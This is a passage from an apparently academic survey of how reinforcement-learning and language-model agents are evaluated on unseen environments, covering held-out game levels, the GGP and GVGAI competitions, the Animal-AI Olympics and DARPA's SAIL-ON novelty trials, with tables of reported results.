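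In the secret version, developers receive a fixed set of practice environments and never see G. A neutral third party has to run the test and keep the secret. This is feasible for a competition, where all agents are submitted at about the same time, and competitions with secret games work similarly. Whiteson and colleagues doubt that a secret G could be used to compare agents over several years, because it would have to stay hidden throughout. To avoid choosing between a secret and a public G, they propose publishing a distribution over many versions of G, drawing one version, and testing the agent on a series of environments from it, though this could take a prohibitive number of trials.

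They tried out the open version on tile coding, a technique that divides the range of each observation, such as the car's position, into tiles and learns a value for each tile. Tile coding works well only if the tiles cover the right range. The experiment compared three types of agent:

- an adaptive agent that started without knowing the range and stretched its tiles as new values appeared
- a baseline agent with fixed tiles wide enough for every environment in the experiment
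- a "cheater" that received the exact range for each environment

The test environments were variations on Mountain Car and two similar tasks, Acrobot and Puddle World. A random process scaled, shifted, inverted or distorted the observations and added noise to the effects of actions. For each type of agent, the researchers tried 3,024 combinations of settings on 25 tuning environments, then ran the best combination once in each of 100 new environments. The new environments were essential because picking the best of 3,024 combinations inflates its tuning score. In all three tasks, the adaptive agent did significantly better than the baseline and roughly matched the cheater.

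The adaptive agent would have had no advantage in a single environment, because the baseline's developer could have looked up the range. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the distribution to favour adaptation. The experiment therefore shows that a generalized environment can detect this kind of adaptability, but not how often it helps on a real problem.

When agents are tested in several environments, scores from one may not be comparable with scores from another. Suppose agent X scores 10 in one game and 500 in another, while agent Y scores 20 and 400. X has the higher average, 255 to 210. If the second game awarded a hundredth as many points for the same play, Y would have the higher average, 12 to 7.5. Whiteson and colleagues suggest counting how often one agent outscores another in the same environment and applying a sign test, which checks whether the winner's share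 of trials is convincingly above half. To choose among many settings, they used Copeland's method, a voting rule that favours the candidate with the best record in head-to-head contests.

When Whiteson and colleagues pooled the three exercises, the adaptive agent with the highest average score was significantly worse, by the head-to-head criterion, than the one that Copeland's method selected. But counting wins ignores margins, so an agent that narrowly wins 60 trials and crashes in the other 40 ranks above its opponent. They therefore prefer average scores where the environments are alike and μ describes a real uncertainty, such as the wind.

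### Tuning on five Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment gave researchers a ready supply of varied environments. The software lets an agent play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console, through a common interface of screen images and 18 joystick actions. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) valued the games partly because independent companies with no algorithm to promote had made them.

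"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" tuned its agents on five games, including Space Invaders, and tested them on 50 others drawn at random from a list of 123. It says that developers should ideally test an agent on the second group only once and change nothing afterwards. The test games revealed a weakness in DISCO, a method that tries to identify the objects on the screen. In Asterix, one of the tuning games, DISCO scored 755, not far below the other learning methods, which scored between 860 and 987. In Zaxxon, a test game, it scored 70, while the best method scored 3,365.

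The test games were unknown only in the sense that nobody had tuned on them, since any developer could already have played them. The researchers also had to prepare for each game. For DISCO and two other methods, they used software to identify the game's background in advance from samples of play that began with moves supplied by a human.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, found that later researchers had applied the split inconsistently. Some chose their settings on the entire suite, and others tuned for each game separately. The games also start in the same state every time and respond identically to identical moves, so an agent could score well by memorizing a sequence of joystick movements. Machado and colleagues added some randomness to the games and called for a return to the split. They wrote that entirely new problems would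 be better still but impractical.

Even with a faithful split, results can depend heavily on chance if the tuning set is small. When Patterson and colleagues chose settings on two of their six environments and tested on all six, the ranking of the four algorithms depended heavily on which two they had drawn, even though they ran every setting 100 times. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, similarly found that the order of two well-known algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, can change dramatically with the choice of Atari games.

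Competition for Atari scores also encouraged methods that work only in a simulator. An algorithm called Go-Explore reset the game to chosen earlier states and explored from there, which some researchers called cheating. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, argue that the complaint arose because the field confuses solving a particular simulator with using it as a stand-in for learning in the world. Resetting the simulator, running a thousand copies and searching through settings in parallel are acceptable only when the goal is to solve that simulator, because a robot or a data centre offers one environment and no second attempt. When the simulator stands in for the world, all the runs used to choose the settings count as experience that a deployed agent would not have had.

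### How many levels an agent needs

A generator can supply far more instances than Atari has games, so researchers could measure how many an agent must practise on before it copes with new ones. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin at the far end of the level. They trained agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and compared a small neural network with a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents completed.

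| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks scored nearly perfectly on those levels but failed a third of the new ones. A researcher who tested only on the training levels would have rated these agents above the ones that had learned the game properly.

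Mazes required even more training. The same researchers generated mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which produces no loops, so a wall-following rule would reach the goal in any of them given enough time. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92.1% of those and 68.1% of new ones. The two success rates matched, at 99.1%, only when agents trained on about 128,000 mazes.

Procgen extended the result to sixteen games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game to close the generalization gap. For the harder version of the games, they recommended training on 500 levels, about the number at which agents begin to generalize. In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and restarted from the first after every failure, roughly as they do when training on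 Atari. They became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

The developers' knowledge of the game still helped the agents. In CoinRun, an agent needs to know its own speed to play well, so the developers painted the speed into a corner of the picture, and agents learned faster this way than with the other methods they tried. Procgen's generators are public, as in the open version of a generalized environment, but its sixteen games give some protection against tuning to one of them. If a developer picks a single setting by its mean score across all sixteen, an advantage specific to one game shrinks by a factor of √16, or four, under the assumptions of the earlier calculation.

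### Held-out sets for language-model agents

Agents built on language models brought the problem back in a cruder form, because their developers can write the answers into the harness. Agent benchmarks typically contain a few hundred tasks, so in principle an agent that only looked up stored answers could get full marks on many of them. *AI Agents That Matter*, by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, surveys 17 such benchmarks, and the table gives the full results.

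| What the benchmark claims to measure | What it should hold out | Benchmarks that did so or planned to |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | New samples | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Samples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Five of the 17 benchmarks passed, and seven had no held-out set and no announced plan for one. The researchers often had to guess which claim a benchmark was meant to support, so the results for individual benchmarks are less certain than the overall pattern. They hold benchmark makers responsible for shortcuts because closing them off once is easier than inspecting every agent for them.

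More recent work suggests that many agents are still prepared for a particular benchmark. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares models across many agent benchmarks, mostly with harnesses designed for each benchmark. One such harness, CORE-Agent, contains prompts written for the tasks in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. The project also built a general harness for comparison. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), 11 of the 13 harnesses in the leaderboard's data have run on only one benchmark, so nobody can tell from those data how these 11 would perform on others.

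Some researchers now separate test tasks more carefully from the tasks an agent learns from. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) studies agents that revise their own memory, skills or harness after mistakes. It set aside the test tasks before the agent began to adapt, kept everything the agent had accumulated frozen during each test, and excluded the results from later revisions. This prevents the agent from adapting to the test tasks. However, those tasks still came from established benchmarks such as WebShop, which developers have been able to study for years. For an agent that manages a communications network, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises holding out not only random seeds but also whole scenarios, such as link failures and days of heavy traffic.

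*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) points to evidence that heavily used benchmarks often stay informative for longer than worst-case analysis suggests. In the best-known study, Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to make new test sets for two popular image collections. Accuracy fell, but the models ranked in much the same order. One explanation is that tuning passes little information about the test to a model. Choosing one of 50 settings, for example, passes on about 5.6 bits (log₂ 50). A harness with pages of instructions for a single benchmark can carry thousands of times as much, so these image-recognition results offer little reassurance about agents that use one.

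## Game-playing competitions with undisclosed games

Developers cannot tune an agent to a game they have not seen. Since 2005, several competitions have relied on this by revealing the games only when the contest begins, after entrants have finished their programs. The competitions differ in what else they disclose, such as the rules, a simulator or the general kind of game, and these choices have had a large effect on which methods win.

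The idea predates the competitions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, traces it to Barney Pell, who in 1992 introduced Metagamer, a program that could play chess-like games from a definition of their rules.

### Rules at the start of the match

The International General Game Playing Competition began in 2005, with Stanford University's logic group as its main organiser. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, review its first eight years. A match runs as follows:

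1. A program called the game manager sends each player its role, the complete rules and two time limits.
2. The first limit, the start clock, gives the player time to study the rules. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules*, this is 5 or 10 minutes.
3. The second limit, the play clock, allows about a minute for each move. After every step the manager works out the new position and tells the players what everyone did.
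4. When the game reaches a final position, the rules determine each player's score.

Agents receive the rules in the Game Description Language, a simple form of logic. For tic-tac-toe, the rules specify that all nine cells start blank, when a player may mark a cell, how a mark changes the board, when the game ends and what each outcome is worth. This description takes fewer than 50 lines, while one for chess may need several hundred. Many of the games are variants of familiar ones, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. Developers therefore know the interface and the general kind of game in advance, but not which specific game their agent will play.

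The first programs judged positions by rules of thumb, such as preferring positions that leave the opponent few legal moves. Cluneplayer, the 2005 winner, used the start clock to play practice games and decide how much weight to give each rule. In the 2006 final, played on a variant of checkers in which captures are compulsory, it gave heavy weight to restricting its opponent, and the best way it could find to do that was to give away its own pieces.

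A method called Monte Carlo tree search then took over. CadiaPlayer won with it in 2007, 2008 and 2012, and by 2013 almost every program used some version. Instead of judging a position by rules of thumb, the program plays many partly random games from it to the end and averages the results. It spends more of these simulated games on promising moves, but keeps checking the others. A common rule is to try next the move with the highest value of

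average result + c · √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations from this position so far, n is the number that began with the move in question, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose that c = √2 and that the program has run 100 simulations. Move A has won 60% of its 80, and move B has won 50% of its 20. A's value is 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94 and B's is 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the program tries B next, because it knows less about B.

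This search suits the competition because it needs only a way to simulate the game, which anyone with the complete rules can build. It needs no prior knowledge of what a good position looks like, so the same code works for every game. *Learning to Play* notes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is less general because people have to design its input and output layers for each game.

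A general player's skill depends partly on its programmer's intelligence, although Genesereth and Björnsson write that it depends on the player's instead. The programmer chose the search method, and once the rules are known, playing well is a matter of planning, with little left to learn about how the game works. Genesereth and Björnsson themselves attribute some of the progress to "tuning and tweaking". Converting the rules into faster code can also speed up a player by orders of magnitude, and that improvement is due to the programmer.

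They also describe two harder contests that would disclose less. In inductive general game playing, the player would have to work out the rules from example matches. In "really general game playing", the player would know only its sensors, its possible actions and a meter showing how well it was doing.

### A simulator without the rules

The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) began in 2014 as a response to contests built around one game. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car-racing competition that ran for more than five years. The entries became faster but contained more and more game-specific engineering, a case of environment overfitting. The organisers of GVGAI wanted to make such engineering impossible.

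They wrote their games in the Video Game Description Language, which describes two-dimensional arcade games in four parts:

- the kinds of object in the game and how each behaves
- what happens when two objects collide, including any change in the score
- how the game ends
- which character in a level file stands for which object

A designer can make a new game by changing a few lines. For instance, one line might make a key disappear when the player's character touches it, and another might open a door if the character has the key.

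Programs in the planning contest had no access to these descriptions. For each object, they received its position, a number for its type and a broad category such as "portal" or "resource". They also received the score, a list of available actions and a simulator, called a forward model, which they could use to copy the current state, try an action and get the resulting state. A program had one second to prepare and 40 milliseconds for each move.

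The two competitions made opposite choices about disclosing the rules, but the effects were similar. *Regular Games* (2025) notes that general game players receive either the rules or a forward model, and that both let them simulate play. A GVGAI program isn't told that touching a monster is fatal, but it can find out in simulation without losing the game, so search again did well.

### From known to unknown games

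*The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition* (Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues) reports how the first entries did on ten training games, ten validation games and ten test games. Entrants had full access to the training games. The validation games stayed on the organisers' server, where entrants could run their programs and see the results without knowing what the games were. Nobody could run a program on the test games before the deadline. The table gives the percentage of plays won for six of the 18 programs.

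| Program | Training games | Validation games | Test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| adrienctx (winner) | 80 | 48 | 51 |
| JinJerry (second) | 66 | 28 | 43 |
| Organisers' sample tree search (third) | 54 | 22 | 32 |
| IdealStandard | 26 | 24 | 27 |
| LCU 14 | 26 | 10 | 11 |
| Random moves | 10 | 8 | 16 |

The three best programs finished in the same order on all three sets, but they won far less often on games their developers had not seen. One possible reason is that those games were harder, but random play won slightly more often on the test games than on the training games, so the test games were not harder in every respect.

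LCU 14 shows most clearly that knowledge of particular games did not help on new ones. It used no search and followed hand-written rules, some for specific training games. It won more than twice as often as random play on those games, but less often than random play on the test games, where it came last.

The winning program, developed by Adrien Couëtoux, used a form of tree search that stores sequences of actions instead of game states. In a game with chance events, the same action can lead to different states, so a program that stores the first one it sees may plan around an unusual outcome. Couëtoux used no learning, but he added a small penalty for returning to recently visited states, which pushed the character towards unexplored parts of the screen.

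A general program can still lose to a narrow one. In Camel Race, a validation game about racing to an exit, first place went to IdealStandard, which mostly looks for short paths to exits and resources. Couëtoux's program did very badly, probably because the reward comes many steps after the right moves and its search did not look that far ahead.

A later study, *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), examines 23 programs from the 2015 competition on 49 games and likewise notes that different programs are best at different games. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe another experiment, in which a researcher gave tree search up to 30 times as much computation per move. It lost somewhat less often but won hardly more often, so the short time limit was not the main difficulty.

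### Learning the organisers' habits

Each round used new games, and the old ones became practice material. For example, the 2014 test games were due to serve as the next validation set. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) reported about 60 public games and 20 unseen ones, and argued that developers could not tune their software to any particular game.

Entrants could, however, tune their agents to the kind of game that these organisers tended to write. The five organisers of the 2014 competition designed all 30 games, using one stock of objects and effects. They also listed features of the games, such as scoring systems, types of character and ways for a game to end, and distributed the games so that every listed feature in the test set also appeared in the earlier sets.

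Jerry Lee, the developer of JinJerry, described using the training games to set weights for several goals, such as approaching exits and collecting resources. He started with equal weights, then raised them one at a time to see what helped. Exploration ended up with a weight of five and collecting resources with a weight of two. These weights reflect what the organisers usually rewarded, although they contain no information about any single test game.

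Later programs chose their methods to suit the game. YOLOBOT, which won four of the eight single-player planning contests held from 2014 to 2018, first checked whether the game involved chance. If not, it searched for an exact sequence of moves. Otherwise, it used Monte Carlo tree search. Other researchers trained classifiers on features of the public games to choose which of several programs should play a new game.

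Checking for chance is sensible in any game, but preferring objects in the "resource" category helps only if the designers usually make resources valuable. The competition's rankings cannot separate knowledge that is useful in any game from knowledge of the organisers' habits, but results on games by outside designers could, much as a second team's generator could test the Artificial Open World. If a later winner's lead over an early one shrank on the outsiders' games, the reduction would be a rough estimate of how much the later winner's developers had gained from knowing the organisers' habits.

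Developers can learn the organisers' preferences in the General Game Playing competition too, since its organisers also compose and select the games. Genesereth and Björnsson mention that they had begun to emphasise games made up of several independent smaller ones. A player that recognises the parts can solve them separately, which saves a great deal of search. Developers who know that the organisers like such games have a reason to write code that detects them.

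### Taking the simulator away

In 2017 GVGAI added a learning track without a simulator. A program had five minutes to practise on three levels of each game and then played two further levels ten times each. The winner used a basic version of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation from the rewards that follow. YOLOBOT, which had been successful with a simulator, did poorly in this track. Its developers blamed the collision model they had written to replace the simulator.

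The organisers relaxed the rules in 2018. They published the three games and two levels of each, let entrants train for as long as they liked, and kept only the other three levels secret. This changed what was unknown, from the family of environments to the instance. The track received two entries, both from one group. The table compares the better one with three of the organisers' reference programs, by average score on each hidden level of games 1 and 3. In game 2, all four scored zero throughout, except that the 2014 planning winner got 2.2 on the last level. (The dashes mean that the organisers did not run the program on that game.)

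| Hidden level | Winning entry | Random moves | DQN, a neural-network learner | 2014 planning winner, with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, first | −2 | −0.5 | 61.5 | 41.7 |
| Game 1, second | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | 48.6 |
| Game 1, third | −1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Game 3, first | 2 | 3.5 | – | 4.2 |
| Game 3, second | 3 | 0.7 | – | 8.1 |
| Game 3, third | 2 | 2.7 | – | 14 |

After 48 hours of training, the winning entry was hardly better than random play. The neural network scored 61.5 on a hidden level that closely resembled one of the two training levels. On the other two levels of the same game, it scored about as badly as the other entries without a simulator. If the organisers had hidden only the first level, they might have concluded that the network had learned the game.

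*Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (2020) describes a learning competition in the same format, with three games and two of each game's five levels made public. A good score there is evidence of generalization to new levels, but not to new games.

### Familiar apparatus, hidden tasks

The Animal-AI Olympics of 2019 borrowed its method from animal experiments, in which a psychologist may let a crow or a rat get used to an apparatus and then use it to set a problem the animal has never met. Matthew Crosby and colleagues did the same with software. They gave entrants a simulated three-dimensional arena and the objects that could appear in it, including food, ramps, movable boxes, walls (some transparent) and zones that ended the trial. Entrants could build as many practice arenas from these parts as they wanted.

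The organisers disclosed ten categories of test but kept the arrangements of objects secret. In a test of object permanence, for example, food might roll behind a wall, and the agent would have to look for it there. Some tests changed the colours of familiar objects, and in others the lights went out. The agent received a camera image and its own speed, and could only move and turn.

Even the best entries passed fewer than half of the tests. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later compared the top two, Trrrrr and ironbar, with 52 children aged six to ten on a selection of the tasks. Children and programs were about equally good at basic navigation. The children did significantly better at making detours, finding food by ruling out places it could not be, and remembering objects that had gone out of sight.

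Entrants knew the apparatus, so an unfamiliar interface is less likely to explain these failures. But they could also prepare for the kinds of task, since the categories were public and psychologists have published many of the original animal experiments. The contest therefore withheld specific problems more effectively than types of problem.

The contests disclosed the following:

| Contest | What developers knew beforehand | What the program received | What stayed hidden from developers |
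|---|---|---|---|
| General Game Playing | Rule language, genre | Complete rules | The game |
| GVGAI planning | Interface, genre, earlier games | Objects' positions, simulator | The game and its rules |
| GVGAI learning, 2017 | Interface, genre, earlier games | Objects' positions, five minutes' practice | The game and its rules |
| GVGAI learning, 2018 | The three games, two levels of each | Screen image or objects' positions | Three levels of each game |
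| Animal-AI Olympics | Arena, objects, categories of test | Camera image, speed | The tasks |

### Language models on the same kinds of game

Language models have changed how well software can play such games without a simulator. In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on six GVGAI games. At each step, a model received the rules in English and the current screen as text, but no simulator and no record of its earlier moves. The table compares the win rate of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model overall, with those of two search programs from 2014, which had the simulator.

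| Game | Gemini 3 Flash | 2014 winner | Sample tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Boulderdash | 0 | 56 | 28 |
| Escape | 96 | 68 | 0 |
| Sokoban, generated levels | 68 | 24 | 40 |
| Sokoban, human-designed levels | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Zelda | 76 | 76 | 24 |

Averaged over the six games, Gemini 3 Flash and the 2014 winner, a search program, both won 54% of the time. The model did better in Escape and Sokoban, while the search program did better in Aliens and Boulderdash. Older models did much worse, and GPT-4o-mini won only about 10% of its attempts across all 118 games. Gemini 3 Flash is no longer among the strongest models, so its results probably understate what the best models can do in late 2026.

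These games were not unknown to the models' developers. Aliens, Boulderdash, Sokoban and Zelda had been in the public training set since 2014, and the models' training data may well have included material about them. In *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues (2026) avoided familiar levels by making three new GVGAI games. All three are mazes with an exit, and two also have keys and locked doors. Across all settings, the models won about 33% of attempts at the simplest game and 17% at the hardest. But they were small versions of Qwen3, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how leading models would perform.

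Another way to make a public game less familiar is to rename everything in it. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, did this with 35 games in the Game Description Language. They tested whether models could apply the rules, not whether they could play well. Given a position and a move, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced exactly the right next position 96% of the time. After five moves, it was right 73% of the time. This five-move figure fell to 64% when the researchers replaced the names in the rules with random strings, and to 52% when they used unrelated dictionary words. The logic was the same in every version, so the original names had helped the model somewhat.

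One game, about farming, had gaps in its rules. The description did not say that a player who buys one commodity loses any other commodity already held, although common sense suggests it. The models applied the missing rule anyway. Models with this habit would lose points in a contest with deliberately strange games.

Other researchers have language models write game-playing programs, which again use search. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2025) used a model to turn rules in ordinary language and examples of play into a Python simulator, which a conventional search program then used to choose moves. They tested this method on ten games, four of them invented for the experiment, and it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine.

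*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to improve the search method of a game-playing agent. The system developed its methods on 50 games, and the researchers then tested them on 19 other established games and 360 newly generated ones. They included the generated games because a language model may already know the established ones. For the 19 established games, a model used the rules to write advice on good moves, and every competing method used the same advice. The new methods ranked above a standard form of tree search in 65% of the training games, 62% of the 19 established games and 70% of the generated games.

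Unlike the 2014 win rates, these figures do not drop on unfamiliar games, but they measure how search methods compare with one another. The leading programs of 2014 also kept their ranking on those games while winning less often. In a separate test against specialised programs for well-known games, the new methods scored 32–41% in Othello and at most 7% in chess, even when the opponents played at their weakest settings.

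## DARPA's tests of unannounced changes to an environment

In a programme that ran from 2019 to 2023, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested agents on games that changed partway through the test. The agents' developers knew the original games well, such as Monopoly and Angry Birds, but did not know what would change, or when. Other teams devised the changes. In the competitions with undisclosed games, by contrast, each game kept the same rules while an agent played it.

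The programme was called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). DARPA (2019) noted when announcing it that systems that can beat the best human players at chess and Go adapt poorly to conditions troops commonly face, such as changing weather, unfamiliar ground and an enemy's surprise moves. The programme used "open world" to mean one where such unforeseen changes can happen. A single lasting change is enough for a world to count as open in this sense, whereas Xu and Ren's open environment keeps producing new problems.

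### Separating the teams

DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), states that researchers had often tested adaptable agents on surprises they had designed themselves. The call split the work between three groups. Novelty-makers would each take one domain that AI systems could already handle and write software, called a generator, to change it. Agent-builders would develop agents that notice and respond to changes in several domains. A government group would check the agents independently and run a final test in a military setting.

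The call also required that the changes should not be easy to predict, either for the agents or for the researchers who built them, a condition close to Chollet's developer-aware generalization. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that DARPA chose ten agent teams and six evaluation teams and put a firewall between them. The interactive domains were Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft, the shooting game ViZDoom and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. By the end, every agent had to deal with changes in three domains and the military domain.

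*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes how these tests worked for Monopoly. The evaluators kept a library of about 45 to 50 changes. They did not publish the generator that produced them, but they published an example generator so that teams could practise.

### What counts as a novelty

DARPA called a situation novel if it violates explicit or implicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. This definition is broad, so the teams developed a list of types of novelty. Holder and colleagues illustrate the final version of the list with chess.

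| Type of change | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece costs the agent one of its own |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
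| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The Monopoly evaluations used an earlier scheme that divided novelties into three types. A class novelty adds a new kind of thing, such as a building that is neither a house nor a hotel. An attribute novelty changes a feature of something familiar, such as the rent on a property. A representation novelty changes how the game is laid out, for example by scrambling the board.

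The type of a change is a poor predictor of its effect. Boardwalk and Park Place are the two most expensive properties in American Monopoly, and a player must own both before building on either. If both change from blue to lime green, the game hardly changes. If only Boardwalk changes color, it becomes a set of its own, and its owner can build on it without owning Park Place.

USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020) quoted a researcher on the Monopoly project as saying that "there is no science of novelty", and researchers still define the term in incompatible ways. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) relates novelty to the agent and separates changes by what the agent can observe and how much they harm its performance. For example, a second cart added to CartPole would be an imperceptible novelty if the agent could not see it and it never affected the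 first. *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, by Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues, defines novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what the agent knows, because otherwise two agents with different experience could never face the same novelty. Holder and colleagues include changes that violate the designer's assumptions. If a developer has written code to detect loaded dice, loading the dice is a novelty by Dannenhauer's definition but not by one based on the designer's assumptions.

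### One trial in numbers

A trial is a series of episodes, such as games of Monopoly. The agent has already trained on the normal version of the environment. At some point in the series, a change takes effect and lasts until the end. The agent cannot go offline to retrain. For comparison, the evaluators run a baseline agent that has no means of adapting.

Kejriwal and Thomas give the example of a trial of 40 games with a change from game 10. If the bank stops paying for houses that players sell back, a player who relies on selling houses in an emergency will go bankrupt more often, and can find out why only by trying to sell one. The results in the table are invented.

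| Games | Baseline agent's wins | Adaptive agent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 (normal) | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 10–12 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 13–37 | 4 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| 38–40 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| All games after the change | 6 of 31 | 15 of 31 |

The adaptive agent raises no alarm during the normal games. It sells no houses in games 10 and 11, then sells one in game 12 and reports a change. The trial counts as correctly detected, with a delay of two games. If the agent had raised an alarm in game 5, the trial would have counted as a false alarm, even with another alarm in game 12.

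Pinto, Renz and colleagues explain in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* why ordinary accuracy would be a poor measure of detection. If a trial has 5 normal games and 95 changed ones, an agent that reports a change from the start is correct on 95% of the games but has detected nothing. The detection delay can also mislead, because evaluators average it only over trials in which the agent correctly detected the change. An agent that reports only glaring changes will have a short average delay, so the delay means little without the share of trials in which the agent detected the change.

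Two further measures describe how well the agent plays after the change. Holder and colleagues define them as follows, where P is the share of games won:

Novelty reaction performance = P(agent, after) / P(baseline, before) = (15/31) / (3/9) = 1.45

Performance task improvement = P(agent, after) / [P(agent, after) + P(baseline, after)] = 15 / (15 + 6) = 0.71

Evaluators also calculate improvement separately for the first and last tenth of the games after the change. Here it rises from 0 to 0.67, which suggests that the agent adapted. Three games are far too few to establish this, so the programme repeated its trials many times.

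The agent won 67% of its games before the change and only 48% afterwards, so its reaction score of 1.45 does not show a full recovery. The score is high because the agent was better than the baseline at ordinary Monopoly. A strong player that never adapts could get the same score. Running the agent again with its adaptation switched off would separate the effect of adaptation from that of skill at the ordinary game. Pinto and colleagues use the same name for a different formula, which divides P(agent, after) by the sum of P(agent, after) and P(baseline, before). Their formula gives 0.59 in this trial, so reaction scores from different papers may not be comparable.

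### How the agents did

In 2021 a team from Arizona State and Tufts universities had the best Monopoly agent on most measures. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, explain that it looks only one step ahead. It puts a money value on each possible next position by adding up four things:

- the value of its unmortgaged property
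- the rent it expects to gain or lose over the next five turns
- the same over five trips round the board
- the benefit of completing and building on a set of properties

The calculation uses rents, prices and the odds of each dice roll as parameters, which the agent updates when it detects that they have changed. The team avoided training a large neural network to evaluate positions because it did not know which version of the game the network would have to handle.

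An independent evaluator ran trials of 100 games against three baseline agents. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the agent correctly detected the change and the percentage of games it won, alongside the best competing team's figures.

| Change | Detected | Detected, best competitor | Won | Won, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76 | 64 |
| Class, easy | 40 | 20 | 71 | 58 |
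| Class, medium | 47 | 20 | 65 | 62 |
| Class, hard | 48 | 24 | 29 | 43 |
| Attribute, easy | 90 | 80 | 70 | 62 |
| Attribute, medium | 90 | 90 | 94 | 69 |
| Attribute, hard | 75 | 20 | 62 | 46 |
| Representation, easy | 52 | 3 | 75 | 58 |
| Representation, medium | 32 | 13 | 78 | 51 |
| Representation, hard | 32 | 20 | 82 | 68 |

The agent's ability to detect a change was only loosely related to how well it coped. It detected only about a third of the medium and hard representation changes but won slightly more often than in the normal game, probably because it calculates values from the current board whether or not it reports a change. It detected nearly half of the hard class changes, yet its win rate fell to 29%. The evaluators' difficulty ratings also predicted results poorly, since the agent won more often after "hard" representation changes than after "easy" ones. Holder and colleagues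 similarly found that, across the whole programme, performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection, that some agents coped without adapting because their methods never relied on the detail that changed, and that nobody had a clear way to measure difficulty in advance.

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, an agent with an explicit model of its world, written in a planning language called PDDL+. Each process has its own entry in the model. In Angry Birds, for example, a bird's flight under gravity and its collision with a block have separate entries. HYDRA predicts what its actions will do and compares the predictions with what happens. When they differ, it searches for a small change to the model that would explain the difference, then plans with the revised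 model. If every bird fell short, it might revise gravity and leave collisions alone. The same design worked in versions of CartPole, Angry Birds and Minecraft, which is some evidence that it wasn't tailored to one game. Mohan and colleagues report quick adaptation only for certain types of novelty.

*NovPhy* (2023) is a test based on Angry Birds, with 40 scenarios that change the game's physics. The researchers told its seven learning agents when the change occurred, so these agents did not have to detect it. Holder and colleagues write that people still did better than the agents.

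### What agent-builders could prepare for

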